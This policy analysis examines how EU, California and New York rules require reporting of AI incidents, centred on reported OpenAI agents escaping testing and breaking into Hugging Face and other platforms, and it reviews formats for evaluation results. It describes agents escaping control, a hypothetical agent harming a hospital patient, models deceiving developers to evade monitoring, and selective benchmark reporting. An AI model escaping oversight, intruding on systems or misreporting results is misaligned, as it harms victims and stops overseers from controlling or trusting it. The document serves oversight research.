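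### Whether the Act covers a model under test

All this assumes that the Act applied. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" leaves out development and testing, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, reaches the same conclusion and adds that Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market, so there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office.

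The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. One official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Parts of the text support the Commission's position. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 115 calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code also covers the "entire model lifecycle". One can also argue that an agent moving through another company's servers is no longer part of a test, whatever its developer intended.

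These arguments work better for a released model than for one that stays in the laboratory. Even if the testing exemption ends when a model escapes, Article 55 still applies only to a general-purpose model that has a provider. The Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The references to development can be read to mean only that a company which sells a model is responsible for how it developed it. A recital can guide how an article is interpreted but can't add a duty to the article.

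However, the Hugging Face case may not depend on this question. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased one, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*. The small-business association DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released and is available in Europe. If it was already on the market at the time of the break-in, testing it again was not testing "before" release. The Code's deadlines also apply when a model contributed to the harm only indirectly, so they could apply even if GPT-5.6 Sol did not play the main part.

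If the unreleased model came from the same large pre-training run as a product already on sale, the Commission would count the two as one model, so the unreleased one was arguably on the market too. OpenAI could settle this in one sentence by saying whether the two came from the same run.

Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, takes a position between the two camps. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because if OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the duty to report the break-in would have been much weaker even though the damage would have been the same. The gap matters because companies run their most demanding tests on models they haven't released. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators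 examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones, and suggests that the Commission clarify the rule through the Code or through guidance. The Code's signatories could promise to report incidents during tests, but for other companies, guidance could only explain the Act, not extend it.

### The letters of 24 August

The Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. The letters were dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

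Press accounts differ on who received the letters and why. The Commission's statements, as the press reported them, are more consistent with each other than the headlines are.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What the Commission said |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology | It had sent requests that week. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had received safety questions. |
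| By 13 September | Thomas Regnier, spokesman | The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. |
| 9 October | Virkkunen | The first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. |
| 14 October | Virkkunen | The requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. |
| November | A spokesperson | New questions to OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with their recent incidents. |

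The Commission publicly confirmed the letters on 1 September, a week after they were sent.

The figure of more than 30 recipients is for the copyright requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a training content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives more than 30 as the total for all the formal requests. Both accounts can be correct if the companies that received safety questions also received copyright requests. The Commission has not said how many companies received safety questions.

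In the safety strand, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, what they do with security advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. A signatory's Model Report should already cover all of these subjects, so the Commission was partly asking companies to provide, or give evidence for, what they should have written down.

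It is less certain whether OpenAI and Anthropic received letters in August. Virkkunen said then that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Regnier said much the same. He added that the Commission was in close contact with both companies, but didn't say whether either had received a formal request. This suggests that the Commission first relied on informal talks with the two companies whose models had caused the trouble, and sent its letters to others.

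### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By October the informal approach had changed. The news agency dpa reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Euronews reported five days later that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

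Some reports say Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, but Constantin, who quotes the speech, writes that Virkkunen named neither. The names came from Euronews and dpa. Both companies had received formal requests by 9 October, but these reports don't establish when the requests were sent. The AI Office may have included the two companies in its August requests without announcing it, or it may have written to them only after finding their documents inadequate. Regnier's remarks fit the second explanation better, but the first remains possible because Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models.

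Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel that same day at a special meeting called by the European Commission to discuss loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them and self-improving AI systems. According to Euronews, the experts warned that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by Maximilian Henning, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

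None of this is a finding that either company broke the law. The Commission can fine a company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer to one of these requests. Regnier had already said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Checking one account against another

In November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been. The number depends partly on how one counts. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and, by the OECD's count, four other platforms. That could be one incident, because it arose from one test, or five, because it had five victims. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, while Euronews wrote of access to three organisations. Without a rule for counting, the Commission can't tell from the totals which company has the bigger problem.

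The Commission can still dispute a company's account without a common format. If a document leaves a question open, officials can ask it formally, as they apparently did. Regnier's comment on the wiki report, that such reports are "not just a tick-box", suggests that officials read them closely. But an official who reads one company's account on its own can find only what is vague or contradictory in it, and would miss an intrusion left out of a clear, consistent report.

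The official needs a second record to catch an omission, and one existed for the attack on Hugging Face. The company detected the attack itself and reconstructed what the agent did before OpenAI came forward. If both companies gave the AI Office a list of the agent's actions, with the account or server affected and the time of each action in the same time zone, software could match the lists in minutes. The comparison would show any actions on Hugging Face's list that OpenAI had missed or left out. It would also alert Hugging Face to any damage that only OpenAI had recorded.

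The Commission's form is for providers, so it doesn't serve this purpose. Article 55 places no duty on victims, and a victim that volunteers its records can send them in any format. Businesses that use the model may also have useful records. In an article about another OpenAI security incident, IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, argues that a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment but that each business must document its own side of the incident.

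The EU has begun to develop a common format for high-risk systems. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a draft form with five sections, including administrative information and data about the system. The Commission wants reporting under Article 73 to follow the OECD's framework where possible. If the form for models used the same categories of harm and the same rule for counting incidents, the AI Office could compare reports from a provider, a hospital that uses its model and the OECD's database. Requiring the date when the provider became aware of its model's involvement would also help, since every deadline in the Code depends on that date.

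A reporting form doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki takeover, and they revealed the attack on RubyGems about four months after it happened. The EU can't fill this gap by testing the models afterwards. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Such tests can show that a model is able to break into a server, but the Commission needs logs from the company or the victim to learn which servers it broke into in May.

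The Act's confidentiality rules cover OpenAI's answers to the Commission. Hugging Face is better placed than almost anyone to spot a mistake in those answers, but it can't compare them with its own records unless the Commission decides to consult it.

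## Common formats for evaluation results

Most large developers publish test scores for their models, but the EU has no common format for those scores. Signatories of the Code choose how to lay out the results in a Model Report, and the Model Documentation Form has no field for them. Researchers have designed several formats that could serve this purpose. EvalCards presents one, fills it in for three existing models, and records what information couldn't be found. A reader comparing two completed cards often still can't tell which model did better.

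### When two scores are comparable

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. One of the best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and chemistry. To compare two developers' scores, a reader needs to know seven things about each test.

| What the reader needs to know | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | A later version may correct mistakes, drop questions or add harder ones |
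| Metric | A strict marking rule may reject an answer that a looser one accepts |
| Prompting | The model may see solved examples first, or an instruction to reason step by step |
| Number of attempts | Extra attempts give the model more chances to succeed |
| Tools | A model with a calculator or web search can answer questions it would otherwise miss |
| Language | A model that does well in English may do badly in Finnish |
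| Model version | An update can raise or lower the score |

The number of attempts alone can make a weak result look strong. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task should score about 30% with one attempt per task. If it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, its expected score rises to about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). Real gains are usually smaller, because a model fails some tasks on every attempt.

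A model's benchmark score can depend on the evaluation harness, the program that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) points out that LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, has MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the harness.

### When software can combine results

Evaluation results are interoperable only if their files share identifiers as well as field names and units. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". A program that treats these names as three models will miss comparisons, but one that merges them may combine results from different versions, because a company can keep a general name when it updates a model.

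Units are easier to fix, but a program still has to treat 0.613 in one source as the same result as 61.3 in another. It also needs information on whether higher or lower scores are better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good if it measures how toxic a model's answers are and poor if it measures the share of programming tasks solved.

### What an EvalCard contains

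Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) began *EvalCards* with a review of 68 papers from 2018 to 2025 on problems with evaluation reports. They found the papers by following citations in both directions from a few influential ones and by searching keywords. They then grouped the shortcomings each paper identified, and the consequences for readers, into three dimensions. Reproducibility is whether others have enough detail to repeat a test. Accessibility is whether people can find and understand the results. Accountability covers evidence about risks and a procedure for challenging the developer's claims.

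The card itself is short.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Modalities | Kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images |
| Languages | The number and names of the languages tested |
| Capabilities | Ability, benchmark, metric, "zero-shot" score (the model saw no solved examples) and score with any other prompting |
| Safety | The same fields for safety tests |
| Outside risk assessments | Evaluator, risk, result and a link to the report |
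| Footnotes | Anything else, such as a link to the test code |

The language field would help the firm planning a Finnish product because it lists the languages a developer has tested, which may be far fewer than those it advertises.

For accessibility, Dhar and colleagues recommend making cards easy to write, read and find. Developers would get templates and completed examples, and wouldn't have to run expensive new tests. Readers would get links explaining each benchmark. The card would appear wherever people obtain the model, whether on its Hugging Face page, in a file called evalcard.md beside its code, or in its API documentation. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and have not yet tested whether readers understand the cards or how much work they would require from developers.

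### Three models, three cards

Dhar and colleagues searched technical reports, model cards, blog posts and code repositories for the information. All three models came out before the Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025.

| Model | Developer | What the team recovered | What it couldn't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | Scores, metrics and prompting for nine capability benchmarks; an average safety score | Safety scores by type of risk; any outside risk assessment |
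| Qwen3-4B-Base | Alibaba | Scores on 11 capability benchmarks; 63 languages tested | Six of the 11 metrics; prompting; safety results; any outside risk assessment |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Google | Scores on 13 capability benchmarks | All 13 metrics; prompting; languages tested; safety results; any outside risk assessment |

OLMo-2 is unusually open, but its card took a lot of work. The scores were in several tables, and the team often had to look up a benchmark's metric in the benchmark's own paper or on its website. The safety score of 80.6 is an average over six datasets. Five scores of 95 and one of 8.6 would give the same average, so a reader can't rule out a serious weakness in one area.

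In its Qwen3 announcement, Alibaba said it had trained the model on 119 languages but didn't clearly identify which of them it had tested. The team used the benchmarks to work out a list of 63 tested languages. The list includes Finnish, but the card gives no separate Finnish score, so the firm would learn only that someone had tested the model in Finnish.

Google's documentation listed the languages it had trained Gemini to work in. Its blog post described a review by an internal safety committee but gave no safety results.

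An empty field on these cards means that the team didn't find the information in the sources it searched. The developer may still have published it, but that may not matter much to a customer choosing a model, since few customers will search as thoroughly as the team did.

### Ranking two models from their cards

Suppose a customer wants to know whether OLMo-2 or Qwen3 has better general knowledge. Each card has a score that looks relevant.

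| | OLMo-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 61.3 | 77.3 |
| Benchmark | MMLU | MMLU-Redux |
| Metric | Exact match | Not stated |
| Prompting | Zero-shot, with step-by-step reasoning | Unknown |
| Attempts and tools | No fields | No fields |
| Language | English | 63 languages across all tests, with none given for this one |
| Model version | 7B-Instruct | 4B-Base |

Qwen3's score is 16 points higher, but the customer can't conclude that Qwen3 is better at answering knowledge questions. MMLU-Redux is a subset of MMLU's questions with errors corrected, so the two models were tested on different sets of questions. It is also unclear how Alibaba prompted Qwen3 and marked its answers.

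The model version is also somewhat uncertain. "Instruct" means that the developer has trained the model to follow instructions, which a "base" model normally hasn't been trained to do. But the Qwen3 card also lists a score of 81.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, which would be surprisingly high for a base model. The scores may belong to a different version of Qwen3-4B.

IFEval looks like a fairer comparison because both cards include it. OLMo-2 scored 72.3 on "Pass@1", and Qwen3 scored 81.2 on "strict prompt accuracy", which gives credit only if an answer follows every instruction in the prompt exactly. "Pass@1" means the model had one attempt, but it doesn't indicate how strictly the answers were marked. If both models were marked the same way on similar prompts, Qwen3 leads by about nine points. If OLMo-2 was marked less strictly, the lead is larger.

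Some score gaps are large enough to be meaningful despite this uncertainty. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, OLMo-2 scored 32.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 89.7. The Gemini card lists no metric, but differences in marking or prompting probably don't explain a 57-point gap.

When Dhar and colleagues couldn't establish how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score in the card's column for alternative prompting. A reader could easily take this to mean that the developer gave the model solved examples. A separate entry for "unknown" would avoid the misunderstanding.

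In the MMLU case, Alibaba could remove most of the doubt with one line, such as "MMLU-Redux, exact match, zero-shot with reasoning, one attempt, no tools, English, Qwen3-4B-Base".

### From model cards to STREAM

EvalCards had several predecessors. In 2019, researchers at Google proposed model cards and researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets. A supplier uses a FactSheet to describe an AI service. Dhar and colleagues argue that neither format suits today's models. The original guidance for model cards doesn't require developers to connect each ability they claim to a benchmark, metric and prompt, and it has no dedicated section for safety tests. A FactSheet describes a whole service, which may contain several models.

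STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, is narrower and much more demanding. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, along with example answers and a three-page template. The criteria cover the danger a test is meant to detect, how the developer scored the answers, how it got the best performance from the model, how human experts performed and what the developer concluded. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

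*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all written before STREAM existed. Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, then all three authors settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

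Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

OpenAI's choice of test version also affected what readers could learn. It used an easier version, in which the model picks one answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models the harder version, in which they must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of problem.

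Reed and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. To put Gemini's results in context, they added human scores to Google's chart and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. But according to a note on the chart, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

All three reports missed the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question or specified what evidence would change the company's conclusions. The AI Office should receive more information on both points, because a Model Report must cover them. However, the Code doesn't require anything as detailed as STREAM's checklist, and STREAM doesn't yet cover cyberattacks or loss of control.

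### Machine-readable records

Every Eval Ever is designed for software to read, while STREAM and EvalCards are mainly for human readers. It stores each test run in a file written in JSON, a common text format that labels every value. The file has sections for who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and the results. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers, so outsiders can look for mistakes behind a score.

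Batzner and colleagues developed the format with feedback from about 150 researchers. They also wrote converters for the output of three popular harnesses, so that many testers don't have to fill in anything by hand. By May 2026, the public collection contained more than 200,000 results. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, both stay in the collection along with their settings.

Evaluation Cards, a separate project from EvalCards, displays these records with missing settings listed by name for researchers and described in plain sentences for policymakers, such as a warning that the documentation doesn't explain how the tester prompted the model. Each score also links to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is actually for MATH-500, a smaller set of questions.

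Reuel and colleagues used the system to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How many results lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test? | 96.5% |
| How complete is the documentation of a typical benchmark? | 10.7% of fields |
| How many pairs of a model and a benchmark have results from only one party? | 98.2% |
| When several organisations measured the same thing, how often did their scores differ by more than 5%? | 94 of 181 cases |

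In 180 pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers had filled in none.

These figures probably make developers look somewhat worse than they are. Some of the records come from public leaderboards, which may leave out settings that a developer gave elsewhere. The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, two identical runs will differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. But neither problem seems able to fully explain a figure of 96.5%. The missing settings included basic ones, such as the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random they are.

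AI bills of materials are machine-readable lists of what a product contains, including its models, datasets and software libraries. Software companies exchange similar component lists, and two widely used formats for these, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe AI models as well. With a bill of materials, a hospital could identify the exact model version inside a product it has bought and look up the right test results, but the list wouldn't usually show how the developer obtained those results.

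### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering a model's training data, computing power, tests and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

| Group | Companies | Average score |
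|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

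The Index's own scores are hard to compare from year to year. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025, which partly explains the 17-point fall. But part of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores also reflect how much effort companies put into taking part. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

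Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published their evaluation results but often left out the details needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of leading models also rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which makes it even harder to compare models on matters such as fairness.

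### How far European standards have got

A harmonised standard could give developers a strong reason to adopt a common format, because following the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. But as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code of Practice first.

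Work on standards for high-risk AI systems began much earlier and has gone slowly. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish key standards by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts.

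So far, one standard has acquired the special legal status. EN 18286, which covers quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A Luxembourg government factsheet on Portail Qualité reports that the responsible committee has published 18 documents and is developing 35 more. Most of the published ones don't have that status. The draft standard on risk management was open for public comment until 11 November, according to a notice from the German standards body DIN (2026).

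The first harmonised standard therefore took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request. At the same pace, if the Commission requested standards for models in January 2027, the first would arrive in mid-2030. The work might go faster, since the committee now has experience. However, the trade union confederation ETUC (2025) reports that the standards bodies decided in September 2025 to postpone new projects outside the Commission's request until they had finished public consultations on their existing drafts.

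A standard might not prescribe a format anyway. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the standard on the accuracy of high-risk systems to cover how providers should choose and check metrics and what they should document. It would probably leave the choice of metric and the acceptable score to each provider. A similar standard for general-purpose models would make reports more complete, but two developers could follow it and still publish scores that a customer couldn't compare.

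Outsiders may also find it hard to influence the details of these standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make their development more transparent.

The EU also has no central database for comparable results. Article 71 of the Act sets one up for high-risk AI systems, most of it public and machine-readable, but there is no equivalent for model reports. A customer comparing five models must find five sets of documents, and a researcher has no assurance that old versions will stay online. A public database could leave out confidential Model Reports. Even the scores that developers already publish would be more useful in one place, with their settings and a permanent identifier for each model version.

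### Do fixed formats make reporting worse?

Fixed formats can go out of date quickly, and EvalCards already shows some signs of this. Its columns separate zero-shot results from the rest, which matters when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. For an AI agent that works on a task for hours, the tools and time allowed may matter more, and the card has no dedicated field for either.

Updating the format solves this problem but can make new results hard to compare with old ones, as happened with the Transparency Index. Every Eval Ever handles this better because its new versions add fields, for example for reasoning models and agents, without changing old records. A format with a few permanent fields and room for additions should therefore last if someone maintains it. McCaslin and colleagues call the current STREAM format version 1 and also expect to revise it.

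Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a developer can fill in every field and still mislead the reader. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always returns "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. A form with fields only for the metric and the score would be complete and correct for both apps.

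Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades, so a developer can't earn marks by filling a field with meaningless text. They show readers which fields are empty, but a developer that doesn't mind this has little reason to fill them in. Public scores can put more pressure on developers to disclose information. In the 2024 Transparency Index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The 2025 results suggest that this pressure doesn't last on its own.

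STREAM gives partial credit for the minimum information and full credit for a good answer, so developers gain less from empty phrases. Experts have to spend time judging each answer. The AI Office couldn't do this for every test of every model, but it could for the few results on which a company's decision to release a model depends.

A fixed format could also encourage gaming. If the EU required scores on one benchmark, developers would have a reason to train their models for it, and the scores would rise faster than the abilities they were supposed to measure. EvalCards, STREAM and Every Eval Ever mostly avoid this because they standardise how a test is described and let the developer choose the test.

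A developer could run a benchmark with ten different prompts and publish only the best result, while stating every setting correctly. Registering the test plan in advance would make this harder. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks in its collection.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping different tests but converting each result to a common scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). If a model takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time, its safety rating is 0 whatever its other results. Leaked test questions can also void a benchmark result. A common scale would be convenient for officials, but Raza and colleagues haven't yet validated theirs in practice. Fixed cut-offs also invite gaming, because a developer could avoid the automatic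 zero by reducing a model's rate of unsafe actions from 20% to 19%.

A complete record of the settings makes it much easier for an outsider to repeat a test. With a closed model, the outsider also needs access to the exact version the developer tested, and only the developer can provide it.

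## One set of facts for several governments

Developers of the most capable models already report to the EU and California, and from 1 January 2027 they will also report to New York. The three governments ask for many of the same facts, but a developer can't satisfy all of them with one report. One report could come close to satisfying both California and New York, because New York copied most of California's definitions. The EU asks for much more detail about an incident, and neither state's law lets a developer file an EU report instead.

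### California, New York and the G7

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the EU threshold for systemic risk. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

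Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model that gives basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. A firm planning a Finnish-language product could check whether the report lists Finnish. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They can file it through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where the public can also report incidents.

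Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California and New York word their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. A framework written for New York should therefore satisfy California, but a vague one that California accepts might fail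 in New York. The states also differ on the summaries about internal use. A developer that prefers to send them every six months only has to inform California, as long as that schedule is reasonable, but it needs New York's agreement.

Large developers must also register with New York, name their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Registration opened on 10 November, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after registration opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

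The G7, a group of large democracies, relies on voluntary reporting. Its Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a questionnaire based on these actions and publishes the answers (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, which it hopes will attract more small companies (OECD, 2026).

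| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Any organisation that volunteers |
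| Documents | Technical file, downstream documentation, copyright policy, training content summary; for systemic risk, incident reports and, under the Code, a framework and Model Reports | Framework, transparency reports, summaries on internal use, incident reports | Same, plus a registration statement | Answers about the organisation's practices |
| What must be public | Training content summary; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary | Framework and transparency reports | Same | The whole report |
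| First incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | No deadline |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | None |

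California's SB 53 may do more than the Code to inform European researchers about safety. It requires large developers to publish a safety summary for every new frontier model on their websites, where anyone in Europe can read it. The Code doesn't always require companies to publish one.

A company could write one safety framework for all three governments, but the framework would have to cover harmful manipulation, which is in the Code but not in the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

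The same model can have different compute totals under EU and California rules. If every figure in the earlier example of a model trained partly on private synthetic data were multiplied by ten, the total under the Commission's counting rules would be 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later changes to the model but doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic data. Without that computation, the total would be 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the state threshold. The developer could truthfully report the higher figure to the Commission and conclude that it has no duties under SB 53.

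### One incident, three clocks

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has signed the Code's safety chapter and sells a model in New York and the EU. The model exceeds every threshold. The developer also uses it internally as an agent that looks for security flaws in the company's network.

At noon on 1 March 2027, the developer learns that the agent has escaped its control and broken into a hospital in Lyon. At noon on 3 March, the hospital reports that the agent switched off a patient monitor and that a patient suffered serious harm as a result. The agent is still in the hospital's systems.

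| Recipient | What starts the clock | Start | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious cyberattack | 1 March | 6 March |
| Police or another suitable authority, under both states' laws | Discovery that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Noon, 3 March | Noon, 4 March |
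| New York's Department of Financial Services | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has happened | Noon, 3 March | Noon, 6 March |
| Cal OES | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 3 March | 18 March |

The EU reporting period starts first because the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. The patient's injury has its own 15-day EU deadline, but the developer can include it in the report due on 6 March. Under the two states' shared definition, loss of control over a model becomes a "critical safety incident" only once it causes death or bodily injury.

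This definition weakens the 24-hour rule, which is meant for emergencies. On 2 March, an agent was loose in a hospital and could plausibly have hurt someone, but neither state required an urgent warning because the agent hadn't hurt anyone yet. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

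If the hospital had stopped the agent before it injured anyone, the developer would probably have owed a report only to the EU. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, regards the narrower coverage as a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

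The developer can reuse some of its answers.

| Question | EU, under the Code | California and New York | Can the developer reuse the answer unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Dates | Date | Yes, in all three |
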